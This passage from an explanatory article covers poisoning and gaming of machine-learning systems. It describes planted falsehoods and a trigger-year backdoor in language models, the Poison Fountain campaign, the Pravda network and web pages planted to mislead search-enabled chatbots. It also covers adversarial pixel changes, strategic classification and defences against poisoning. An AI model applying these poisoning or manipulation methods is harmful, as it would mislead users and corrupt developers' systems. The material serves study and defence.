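Slocum and colleagues also examined the models with probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input. In the strictest test, the probes could distinguish most planted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible falsehoods. A claim that contradicts little of what a model has already learned therefore seems easier to plant and harder to detect.

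These results are limited evidence about attacks because the researchers controlled the last stage of training, and half of the documents in that stage supported the false claim. An attacker on the web would supply a tiny share of the documents in a much earlier stage, and the developer would then train the model further. Training on paraphrases of a single text also gave weaker results than training on varied documents. The experiment shows what a planted claim can do once a model has thoroughly learned it, but not that an outsider could get a commercial model to learn it that well.

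A model can also pick up behaviour that the planted data never describe. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary of experiments in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot hero in the film *Terminator 2*. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the year of the first film, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's villain. The planted examples contained only good goals, so a filter for harmful text would have had nothing to remove. The model had presumably learned about both films during pretraining and combined that knowledge with the new examples. These researchers also controlled the model's final training, so the same limit applies.

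### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, a group opposed to AI began a public attempt to corrupt language models through their training data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes the project, which asks website owners to hide links to corrupted data in their pages. The group hopes that the programs AI companies use to collect web text will follow the links. On its website, the group cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and says it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

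The planted material is mainly code with logic errors and other bugs. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that five people are involved, some of whom work for major AI companies. That detail comes from the group's contact with *The Register*, another news site. The idea draws largely on research that Anthropic published in October 2025, apparently the joint experiments with 250 documents.

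Those experiments give the project less support than its members suppose. A small, fixed number of documents was enough because a trigger separated them from everything else in the training set. Faulty code with no trigger is diluted by a lot of working code, and it is meant to cause general damage, which depends on its share of the training set. Training sets already contain many accidental bugs, and models trained on them have still learned to write useful code.

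The group might still make up for this with scale, since it promises a practically endless supply of corrupted code. But more pages help only if they reach a training set, and Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many sites would take part or how easily AI companies could remove the material. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) follows Poison Fountain's output from its public web addresses towards a training set, and notes that nobody had previously measured the output of such tools in use. It also notes that StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, was trained on files from code repositories. Faulty code on an ordinary website would not have entered that training set unless someone had also uploaded it to a repository.

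Nobody appears to have shown that Poison Fountain has affected a deployed model. Finding its code in a training set would not prove an effect, because a filter might remove it later or the model might learn little from it. The clearest evidence would come from training two otherwise identical models, one with the material and one without, and comparing the code they produce. Only the developer of a commercial model can do that for it.

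A chatbot that quickly repeats a new false claim did not necessarily learn it from poisoned training data. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who invented a ranking of journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put it on his website, and found leading chatbots repeating it less than 24 hours later. Pretraining a large model takes far longer than a day, so the chatbots had almost certainly found the page by searching the web when someone asked.

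## Misleading a system after it has been trained

The invented hot-dog ranking almost certainly misled chatbots without changing what they had learned. There are three ways to mislead a trained system like this:

- Someone feeds the system a false reading, for example from a phone that reports a position miles from where it is.
- Someone alters an input slightly so that the system misclassifies it, as a spammer does by adding "invoice" to a message.
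- A person changes their behaviour to score well, without changing what the score is meant to measure.

A better sensor would stop the false position, but it would not help if a lender's program favours people who call a lot and a borrower makes extra phone calls to benefit, because those calls really took place.

### A traffic jam made of phones

A system can also reach a false conclusion from accurate sensor data. In *Google Maps Hacks* (2020), the artist Simon Weckert describes pulling 99 second-hand phones through Berlin in a handcart. He moved at walking pace while the phones sent their locations and movements to Google, according to The Guardian's *Berlin artist uses 99 phones to trick Google into traffic jam alert* (2020). Google Maps then showed heavy traffic on streets that were nearly empty.

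All 99 phones accurately reported that they were on the street and moving slowly. The news site NDTV explains that Google estimates traffic from the number of phones on a street and their speed. This works as long as most of the phones are in separate vehicles, and Weckert's were not.

Suppose a program averages the speeds of all the phones on a street. With ten cars driving at 50 km/h and 99 phones moving at 4 km/h, the average is about 8 km/h. Google Maps would also direct other drivers around the apparent jam, as 9to5Google points out, leaving fewer fast-moving phones to show that the street is clear. If eight of the ten cars take another route, the average falls to about 5 km/h.

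Weckert needed only 99 phones in a city with millions because he put them all on one street. The evidence that the trick worked comes mainly from his own account and video. NDTV noted that he had shared no further details, so the video could have been faked. But the trick fits what is publicly known about how Google measures traffic.

### Small changes that add up

An adversary may be able to change a classifier's answer by altering the input only slightly, because the classifier adds up many features. For example, a simple classifier might tell handwritten 7s from 1s using 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It would multiply each brightness by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, add the results, and answer "7" if the total is above zero.

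Suppose a picture of a 7 has a total of 1.5. The adversary darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Ignoring pixels that are already fully black or white, the total falls by

784 × 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 1.57

This takes the total just below zero, so the classifier outputs "1", though a person would hardly see a difference. If each pixel were darkened or brightened at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the total would typically move by only about 0.06.

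With n features of equal weight, the effect of an adversary's changes is proportional to n, while the effect of random changes of the same size is proportional to √n. The adversary's advantage is therefore √n, which is 28 for 784 pixels and about 390 for a colour photograph with 150,000 values. Because this advantage grows with the number of features, testing a classifier with random changes is a poor guide to how it will perform against an adversary.

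To get the full effect, the adversary has to know the sign of every weight. If a substitute model gives the right sign for three quarters of the pixels, the adversary gets half the effect, because the wrong quarter cancels a third of the gain from the rest. A neural network does more than add up weighted pixels, but an adversary can calculate its slope at a particular picture and, for a small enough step, treat that slope as a set of weights.

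An attacker can't change some features without defeating the purpose of the attack. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a spam message with a link to malware. The spammer could make the message look more innocent by removing the link, but then it would no longer lead anyone to the malware.

### Paying to reach the pass mark

Hardt and colleagues built a theory around such costs. Their opening example is school admissions. Studies have found that pupils do better if their parents own many books, so an admissions program might count the books. Parents who learned of this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues describe such gaming as gaining an unintended advantage by methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules.

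They treat classification as a game with two players. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant then decides whether to change their features before Jury classifies them. If x is Contestant's original set of features, Contestant picks the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

where f(y) is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c(x, y) is the cost of moving from x to y. Going from rejection to acceptance is therefore worth 2, and Contestant moves only if it costs less than that. Jury's score is the share of people whose classification is right for their original features, before they changed anything.

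Suppose a college wants to admit everyone whose honest test score would be 70 or more. Admission is worth 3 to each applicant, and tricks that raise the score without improving the applicant cost 0.2 a point, so an applicant will use them to gain up to 15 points. If the cutoff is 70, someone at exactly 55 would gain nothing overall, and Hardt and colleagues assume that such people don't use the tricks.

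| | Pass mark of 70 | Pass mark of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Who passes | Everyone above 55 | Everyone above 70 |
| Unqualified people who pass | Those between 55 and 70 | None |
| Who pays for extra points | Unqualified people between 55 and 70 | Qualified people between 70 and 85 |

Raising the mark to 85 restores the intended cutoff, except for an applicant whose honest score is exactly 70. But an applicant with an honest score of 72 must now spend 2.6 to get a place worth 3. If applicants are spread evenly over these scores, total spending on tricks is the same under both marks, and the higher mark only shifts it from unqualified applicants to qualified ones.

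Jury's score ignores the effort applicants spend on gaming, so in the basic game the mark of 85 is better. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) points out that a firm may accept a result in which everyone wastes effort on gaming, while a planner concerned with general welfare may not. The qualified applicants spend that effort to get the correct answer from a system that no longer takes their honest scores at face value, so they are not adversaries.

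No single pass mark works if costs differ between people. Suppose each point costs half the applicants 0.2 and the other half 0.5, so that they can add up to 15 and 6 points respectively. A pass mark of 85 is right for people with low costs, but it rejects qualified people with high costs whose honest scores are between 70 and 79. A pass mark of 76 is right for people with high costs, but it admits unqualified people with low costs whose honest scores are 61 or more.

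### When the best rule is easy to find

Finding the best rule can be difficult even with perfect information. Hardt and colleagues proved that for general costs, getting close to the best possible score is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to the more modest aim of finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve. No method can always find such a rule in a reasonable time, unless two classes of problem that computer scientists believe to be different turn out to be the same.

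The problem becomes much easier if the cost is separable, meaning that

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

for some functions c₁ and c₂. Buying books has this form, because going from 50 books to 100 costs whatever the extra 50 cost. Everyone will aim for the accepted y with the lowest c₂, and they can afford it if their own c₁(x) is more than that number minus 2. Whatever rule Jury publishes, the people who end up accepted are therefore those whose c₁ is above some threshold. Jury only has to find the best threshold, even if the true distinction between the classes is too complicated to learn.

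That is convenient for Jury, but even the best rule may classify poorly. If the families who can cheaply acquire 500 books are not the ones with able children, no threshold will separate the able children from the rest.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than an ordinary support vector machine when reviewers gamed the system even a little, and it tolerated errors in the estimated difficulty of gaming the system. But they simulated the gaming with a model of what spammers would do, rather than observing how real spammers reacted.

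A designer can also change the incentive instead of the mark. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as the way to do this. In the college example, suppose the college investigates one successful applicant in five and fines any whose honest score was below 70. With a fine of 12, an unqualified applicant has a four-in-five chance of gaining 3 and a one-in-five chance of losing 12, so the expected gain is zero even before the cost of any tricks. The mark can then stay at 70, and qualified applicants pay nothing. This assumes that an audit can discover honest scores. The college would still need the test because investigating everyone costs too much.

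Many designers instead keep the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues consider this unreliable because information leaks and outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a revised version of their paper, Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg report about a lender that judged applicants by their phone data. According to the report, a fraudster studied the lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

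### Paid to act like a high earner

Björkegren and colleagues wanted to know how much accuracy a system loses when people game it, and how much more it loses when those people know its rule. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, Kenya, where phone-based loans are common. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they built an app that recorded how participants used their phones and paid them according to what it inferred.

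The participants first used their phones without any incentive. Then the app made random offers to pay for a single type of action, such as 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call that week. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each kind of behaviour was to change. People could alter texts more easily than calls, and what they sent more easily than what they received. A participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as one at the 10th.

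In the last stage, participants got a different kind of offer, such as up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a high income. It was random whether the payment came from a standard rule or a "strategy-robust" one, and whether the app disclosed the rule. In an example of a disclosed rule from the 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the payment starts at 200 shillings, falls by 1 for every 10 texts sent and by another 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, and rises by 5 for every 10 calls made.

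The robust rule anticipates the response to its own weights. Björkegren and colleagues assume that changing a behaviour by an amount d costs ½ × c × d², so each further step costs more than the one before. A person who earns β per action will stop when one more action costs as much as it pays, at

d = β / c

The standard rule for income subtracted 0.395 US cents per text sent and added 0.625 cents per call made. With estimated costs of 0.035 for texts and 0.591 for calls, an average participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only one extra call. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls but cut the weight on texts to 0.107 cents, which lowered the expected change to about three fewer texts a week.

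Gaming does damage mainly because people respond by different amounts. When some can drop 20 texts and others only two, the program can't use a low count to separate high earners from people who are just good at gaming. If everyone responded by the same amount, the designer could subtract it.

The researchers measured error as the square root of the average squared difference between what the app paid and what it should have paid. The results combine three targets: income, intelligence test score, and overall phone activity.

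| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from behaviour without incentives | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| With incentives, rule kept secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| With incentives, rule disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23% and the robust rule's error by 13%. For a designer who now relies on secrecy, the relevant comparison is between the disclosed robust rule and the secret standard rule, and the robust rule's error was about 8% higher. The revised paper gives 23% and 9.3%, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. The harm to the standard rule is therefore well established, but the size of the smaller loss is less certain.

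Knowing the rule seems to have mattered more than wanting to game it. Participants who were told only to act like high earners made about 7 fewer calls than usual and sent 14 more texts, both changes in the wrong direction. Those who saw the standard or robust rule made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. All four averages could be due to chance, but the pattern is consistent with the errors in the table.

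The experiment is better evidence about gaming than about lending. Phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in income between participants, so the income rule had little accuracy to lose. Its typical error was also larger than the average payment of about $3. Real borrowers would have more at stake and more time to experiment. They might also discuss the rule with each other, which the participants had little reason to do in a week-long challenge.

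The model also leaves out changes that improve the thing being measured. An applicant who studies for a test raises their score and knows more afterwards. Designers may want to encourage studying, but a rule that discounted every behaviour people can change would discourage it.

### Web pages written for chatbots

When a user asks a question, a chatbot with a search function looks for web pages, adds their text to the prompt and writes an answer based on that text. A new page can affect an answer as soon as the search engine finds it, without the developer retraining anything.

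The journalist Thomas Germain tested this with the hot-dog ranking, which he described in the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026). He spent 20 minutes writing the article, which ranked him first and cited a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search all repeated its claims. Anthropic's Claude was not fooled, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

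One page was enough because no others competed with it. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's records showed practically no searches for the topic. A subject with little reliable information is called a data void. A false claim about a well-covered subject would have to outrank many honest pages, and the chatbot might detect the contradiction. The test was also informal and used a harmless claim, but Germain told Scientific American that he tried it after a tip that people across the internet were already doing the same thing.

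The Pravda network, a much larger operation, consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read these articles, and The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

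The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the network may be intended for chatbots rather than readers. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, its researchers call this "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for "large language model"). In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that it had tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers.

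Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

Part of the gap comes from method. According to *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, did not publish all of them, and counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. The two tests also covered different chatbots.

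All 34 citations appeared in the 320 answers to the ten questions about narrow claims, and none in answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly because reliable sources have not covered the subject. They see little evidence of successful grooming, which they argue would have led to citations across all kinds of questions.

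Their data support the first conclusion better than the argument about grooming. An adversary's text, whether a chatbot gets it from training or from a search, should have the most influence where honest text is scarce. Both explanations therefore predict trouble on narrow questions. A data void doesn't rule out intent, since Germain used one on purpose. Lawfare describes false stories that spread through fringe outlets until AI systems pick them up, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids artificially.

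A link to a Pravda page suggests that the chatbot found the page by searching. It is not evidence that the network's articles changed what any model learned, though the Alliance for Securing Democracy states as fact that they enter the training data of major chatbots. Only a developer could check that directly. Thirteen questions asked on one day also cannot show how often users meet such claims, and all the models tested have since been replaced. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal test in November 2025 that found no Pravda links, but the test was too small to show a trend.

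### When manipulated inputs become training data

A developer who retrains a system on the inputs it has received can turn evasion into poisoning, even if nobody intended it. Suppose spammers add "invoice" to 50 messages only to get them past the small firm's filter, and the recipients mark all 50 as spam. If the firm retrains the filter on those messages, the filter will block real invoices, just as it did when an adversary sent 50 such emails to poison it.

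If the firm instead trains the filter on the filter's own verdicts, the 50 messages enter the training set as legitimate mail because they got through. The spam probability for "invoice" then falls from 9% to 4%, and the spammers' trick works better than before. As with the patrols that produced their own evidence, the system's mistake produces data that reinforces the mistake.

Retraining on correct labels may not fix the problem. In the example of the college with a pass mark of 70, everyone who paid for extra points scored exactly 70. If the college later finds out who was really qualified, it will see that nearly all of these applicants were not, and it will raise the mark to 71. The next year, people will pay to reach 71, and the mark will rise again.

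If applicants are spread evenly, this stops at 77 or 78 instead of continuing to 85. At that point, about half of the people who raise their scores to reach the mark are qualified, so rejecting them all would cause as many errors as accepting them. The college still admits unqualified applicants from about 63 upwards. It cannot learn from its data that a mark of 85 would separate qualified from unqualified applicants, because nobody has yet had a reason to respond to that mark.

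Retraining can also cycle between rules without settling on one. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule based on three behaviours, one of which best predicted the right decision but was also the easiest to change. Half of the people found manipulation ten times as easy as the rest did. After each round, the designer retrained the rule on the latest behaviour.

| Rule | Weight on the easily changed behaviour | Squared error on its training data | Squared error in use |
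|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| After one retraining | −0.02 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| After two | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| After three | −0.02 | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.29 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The original rule rewards the easily changed behaviour, so people inflate it. The behaviour then no longer predicts anything, so retraining moves the weight to the other two, which people start to manipulate. They also stop inflating the first one, so in the next round it looks reliable again and retraining restores its old weight. The simulation was still alternating after 1,000 rounds.

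Each of these rules did well on the data it was trained on, so a designer who tested it only on past behaviour would have approved it. The robust rule did much worse on that test but far better in use. Björkegren and colleagues chose the numbers to show how badly retraining can fail, but retraining often does less harm. In a similar simulation in the 2020 paper, the designer kept the data from every earlier round instead of only the latest. The rule gradually improved, but took about a thousand rounds to come close to the robust one.

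Pages written to mislead a chatbot that searches the web can also become training data, because the programs that collect text for pretraining may copy them. If a user asks the chatbot which technology journalist is best at eating hot dogs and posts its false answer on a blog, the user adds another page with the same claim without meaning to mislead anyone.

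## Detecting deliberate corruption and limiting its effect

Someone who believes the false hot-dog ranking and someone spreading it on purpose could write identical blog posts, so a program that sees only the text can't tell them apart. Developers can look for other evidence, such as who submitted an example and when. They can also train a system so that no small group of examples has much effect on its answers, which doesn't require knowing anyone's intentions.

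### Why data alone cannot reveal intention

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no detector can distinguish a planted trigger from an ordinary feature without assuming something about honest data or about the attack. Their argument rests on three premises:

1. A detector that sees only the dataset has to treat identical datasets identically.
2. An adversary can plant a pattern that honest collection could also have produced.
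3. Honest datasets already contain patterns that work as triggers, although nobody planted them.

The same dataset can result from innocent causes or from deliberate corruption, so any classification a detector gives it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

The first premise is true of any program that doesn't use randomness, and adding randomness wouldn't help. An experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues supports the second. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the label "cat" unchanged. Classifiers trained on the result tended to label other pictures "cat" when a hat was added. Every label in the altered pictures was correct, and cats in hats exist. The pasted hats looked only partly realistic, but the researchers point out that more careful editing could make them look natural to a person.

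For the third premise, they used an unmodified ImageNet and found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier label it "tennis ball". This example is fairly weak, since the altered picture does contain a tennis ball. They also cite a better one, in which adding antlers to pictures of other things made a classifier more likely to label them "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most known types of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

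To judge whether a batch of reports is an attack, the firm needs to know how often honest people send similar batches, and it can't learn that from the batch itself. Suppose the firm believes that 1 batch in 100 comes from an attacker, and then receives the rival's reports of 23 genuine spam emails about invoices. If honest people and attackers are equally likely to send such a batch, then by Bayes' rule the probability of an attack stays at 1%, even after the firm has read every email. If the firm instead assumes that honest batches contain that many invoice emails one time in 50, and attackers' batches half the time, the odds of an attack rise by a factor of 25 and the probability becomes about 20%.

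The argument rules out a detector that works on every dataset, but it does not show that attackers usually imitate honest data. Many attacks in the literature use crude triggers, such as a small coloured square. The argument is also weaker where people know how honest data behave. Khaddaj and colleagues stress that people lack this knowledge for images, because hardly anyone has described the distribution of image datasets mathematically.

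### Evidence from outside the dataset

A detector can also examine a dataset's history. An unusual rise in reports revealed the ransomware variants on VirusTotal, and their shared compile time suggested a single origin. Neither clue required anyone to judge whether a particular file looked malicious.

The small firm can use records of which account sent each report, when, and what else that account has reported. Suppose all 23 emails arrived from one account within an hour. If honest customers with that many invoice scams report them this quickly one time in 100, and attackers do so half the time, the odds of an attack rise by another factor of 50. The probability of an attack then goes from 20% to about 93%, provided that the timing is separate evidence from the content.

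A rival who knows about these checks can spread the reports over several weeks and many accounts. The argument from identical datasets then applies again, to the emails and the records together. But imitation is now harder, because the rival needs time and many accounts as well as the right words.

In some cases, an attacker who imitated ordinary data perfectly would also defeat his own attack. Only 2% of the firm's ordinary spam mentions invoices. If the rival reports enough other spam that only 2% of his reports mention them, the overall share stays at 2% and "invoice" remains a sign of legitimate mail. This protects the filter only against attacks that work by changing how often something common occurs. A backdoor can use a trigger so rare that honest data provides no frequency to compare it with.

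Web text is harder to trace. A page's address identifies the site, but anyone may have written the comments below the article. Graf and colleagues studied corruption that enters through such comments. Addresses can also change owners. Graf and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Carlini and others on datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the files, in which an attacker can buy a listed address and replace what is there. A developer could catch the switch by recording a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, when the list is made. However, this check would also reject pages that had changed for legitimate reasons.

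### Filters for suspicious examples

Many defences look for training examples that differ from the rest and delete them before training. All of these defences require assumptions, so a defender has to choose which to make. Khaddaj and colleagues find that some existing filters assume planted examples look unusual in a network's internal features, others assume the trigger is small or has a certain shape, and others assume planted examples don't help a model classify clean ones. An adversary who knows which assumption a filter makes can often choose examples that violate it.

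Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more example changes the model:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average score for the given label on examples with the feature, when k of the training examples have it. As k grows, a backdoor trigger goes from having no effect on the model's output to determining it, so at some k, adding one more example must have a large effect. If some natural feature has an even stronger effect, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

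The method flags whatever the model has learned most effectively from a small number of examples, without trying to determine intent. It can therefore flag honest data, such as pictures of a rare dog breed, which quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed.

To test the method, the researchers trained 100,000 models per experiment on random subsets of the CIFAR-10 pictures, estimated each picture's effect, and usually removed the 10% with the highest scores. They compared it with older filters, including Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers in the internal features, and Inverse Self-Paced Learning, which looks for examples that don't help with the others. The table gives the final model's accuracy on pictures that contain the trigger, so a low figure means the backdoor still works.

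| Planted pictures | No filter | Spectral Signatures | Inverse Self-Paced Learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, wrong labels | 20% | 31% | 86% | 85% |
| 5%, wrong labels | 11% | 13% | 85% | 84% |
| 5%, correct labels | 42% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| 10%, correct labels, simpler attack | 52% | 72% | 71% | 85% |

Only the new method, of the three, worked in all four rows, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about two percentage points. Most of the pictures it removed had not been planted. In the first row, at most 750 of the 5,000 deleted pictures were planted.

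The new method also needed some adjustment. In another experiment, 5% of the pictures were planted, and a random half of the dataset contained enough of them to bring the backdoor to full strength, so adding one more made no difference. The strength measure ranked a planted picture above an honest one only 61% of the time, even in a check that used knowledge of which pictures were planted. Training on 30% of the pictures instead of half raised this to 99%. A real defender wouldn't know how large the attack was, and so might not know which setting to use. Also, no one had designed these attacks to get past the new method.

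The routine filters that developers apply to web text are not designed to detect planted text, and Graf and colleagues found that they did little to separate planted comments from real ones. After text extraction, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. A filter for duplicate documents had no effect, probably because each comment was on a different page.

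Monitoring the finished system's accuracy is not enough to detect an attack on one case, because such an attack hardly changes it. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports that the average success rates in the literature hide large differences between cases, so a firm can learn little from an average of 60% about how exposed its own invoices are.

### Limiting the influence of each example

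A defence can also keep suspicious examples but limit how much each one affects the classifier. For instance, the single point at 1,000 ruined the classifier based on class averages, but it would not have moved the boundary if the classifier had used each class's median, or middle value.

That example slightly understates how far the median can move, because all the honest points had the same value. Suppose the 100 honest points in class A are spread evenly between 1 and 3, and the adversary adds ten large ones. The median moves up five places in the ordering, from 2 to 2.1, whether the planted points are at 10 or at 1,000. The average would rise to 2.7 in the first case and to almost 93 in the second. To move the median outside the honest range, the adversary would need to add about as many points as there are honest ones.

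The median limits the effect of corrupted points, but it also ignores how far away the honest points lie. If the data follow a bell curve, the median needs about 57% more examples than an average to estimate the centre as precisely.

The median also protects less well when there are many features. If ten planted pictures can shift the median of each of 784 pixels by 0.1, they can move the centre of the class by 0.1 × √784, or 2.8. More elaborate methods reduce this effect, but Khaddaj and colleagues note that the guarantees for these methods often rest on strong assumptions about the honest data, such as that extreme values are very rare.

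A limit can apply to people instead of examples. If the firm counts at most two reports from any account, only two of the rival's 23 emails count, and 4 of 102 spam emails mention invoices. The spam probability for the word then rises from 9% to 16%, instead of to 50%. To get all 23 counted, the rival needs 12 accounts. The limit works only as well as the firm can tell from its records which reports come from the same person. It also discards most of what a conscientious customer reports.

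### Votes from separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of corrupted data on neural networks by dividing the training set into separate parts, training a model on each, and giving the answer with the most votes.

Levine and Feizi assign each example to a part by a fixed calculation on the example itself, such as the sum of a picture's pixel values. Adding or removing an example therefore changes only one part, and so at most one vote. If the firm instead assigned its emails to parts in rotation as they arrived, one planted email at the start would move every later email to a different part.

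Suppose 700 models call an email legitimate and 200 call it spam. Each planted email can turn at most one vote, which shortens the lead by two. After 249 planted emails the vote is at worst 451 to 449, and after 250 it may be tied. Fewer than 250 inserted emails therefore cannot change the answer, whatever they contain and however much the adversary knows. In general, the number of changes that an answer is sure to survive is

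(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

rounded down, after subtracting one from the lead if a tie would go to the runner-up. Altering an email counts as removing one and inserting another, which may affect two models, so the guarantee covers only 124 altered emails.

The arithmetic does not assume that the data is honest. But the guarantee is useful only if models trained on small parts of the data mostly agree on the right answer, and that depends on the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10 images. The last column shows how many insertions or deletions the system could withstand and still give the right answer for half of the test images.

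| Images | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | None, as under half were right |

Digits are simple enough to learn roughly from 50 examples. A single model in the first row was right only 77% of the time, and the vote made up most of the difference. The CIFAR-10 pictures need far more examples. An ordinary network in the experiments of Khaddaj and colleagues got about 87% of them right, but its design was different, so the comparison with 70.2% is only approximate. In return for that loss of accuracy, the defence protects against nine changes in 50,000 pictures. Shafahi and colleagues altered about 50 pictures in their attack on the same collection,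 which counts as 100 changes.

The defense loses much less accuracy if the adversary can change only labels. Each model can then learn what the pictures look like from the whole collection, while using only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the predictions for half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels.

### A stable answer may still be wrong

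These votes guarantee that an answer won't change, but a stable answer can still be wrong. For example, a filter that labels every email legitimate, whatever data it learns from, never changes its answers. Balcan and colleagues therefore designed a method that guarantees correctness. It gives a share η with each answer, and the answer is right as long as the correct rule is among the candidates and the adversary has corrupted no more than that share of the data.

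The filter that uses only the share of capital letters has 1,000 training emails, spread evenly from 0% to 100% capitals, and a cut-off at 50% fits all of them. If an adversary may have altered up to ten, the true cut-off could be anywhere from 49% to 51%, since any cut-off in that range fits at least 990 of the emails. The filter can guarantee its answer for an email with 30% capitals, because every cut-off in the range gives the same answer, but not for one with 50.5%, where the answer depends on the cut-off.

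Balcan and colleagues proved that no method can do better than this for a given budget, because where plausible rules disagree, the data fit both answers. An adversary can still exploit the method by planting emails that make plausible rules disagree about more messages. The filter then gives no guarantee for those messages instead of misclassifying them with confidence, and somebody has to read them. If no candidate rule is perfect, the guarantee is weaker, and an adversary can cause a mistake that every fairly accurate candidate would also have made.

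### When the adversary knows which case matters

Kearns and Li's limit concerns average error. An adversary who wants one particular email misclassified can use every corrupted example for that purpose, while the firm has to protect every email because it doesn't know which one is the target.

Suppose the firm's mail comes in 50 equally common kinds, and the filter learns a label for each kind separately. Each kind has 200 emails in a training set of 10,000, and the adversary can change 100 labels. They can flip half the labels of one kind, which leaves the filter guessing about that kind. If they have to pick the kind in advance, this affects 2% of future mail and adds 1 percentage point to the error rate. If they know which email matters before they act, they can target that email's kind, whichever it is, so that the filter does no better than chance on that email.

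The risk grew 50-fold because the filter had 50 labels to learn independently. The VC dimension, d, is a general measure of this freedom. It is the largest number of inputs for which the candidate rules can produce every combination of labels. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) that if one candidate is perfect, the lowest error a learner can guarantee against such an adversary is proportional to d × η, where η is the share of the data the adversary controls. Rules that add up weighted features have a VC dimension one more than the number of features. In the worst case, a filter with 1,000 weighted words may therefore have little protection once the adversary controls around 0.1% of the emails.

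The method that achieves this error also takes a vote. At η = 1%, it divides 10,000 emails into 700 groups of about 14, and the adversary can reach at most 100 of those groups. With a million emails, it forms more groups of the same size, because the number of emails the adversary controls grows with the dataset. More data therefore doesn't make each voter more accurate.

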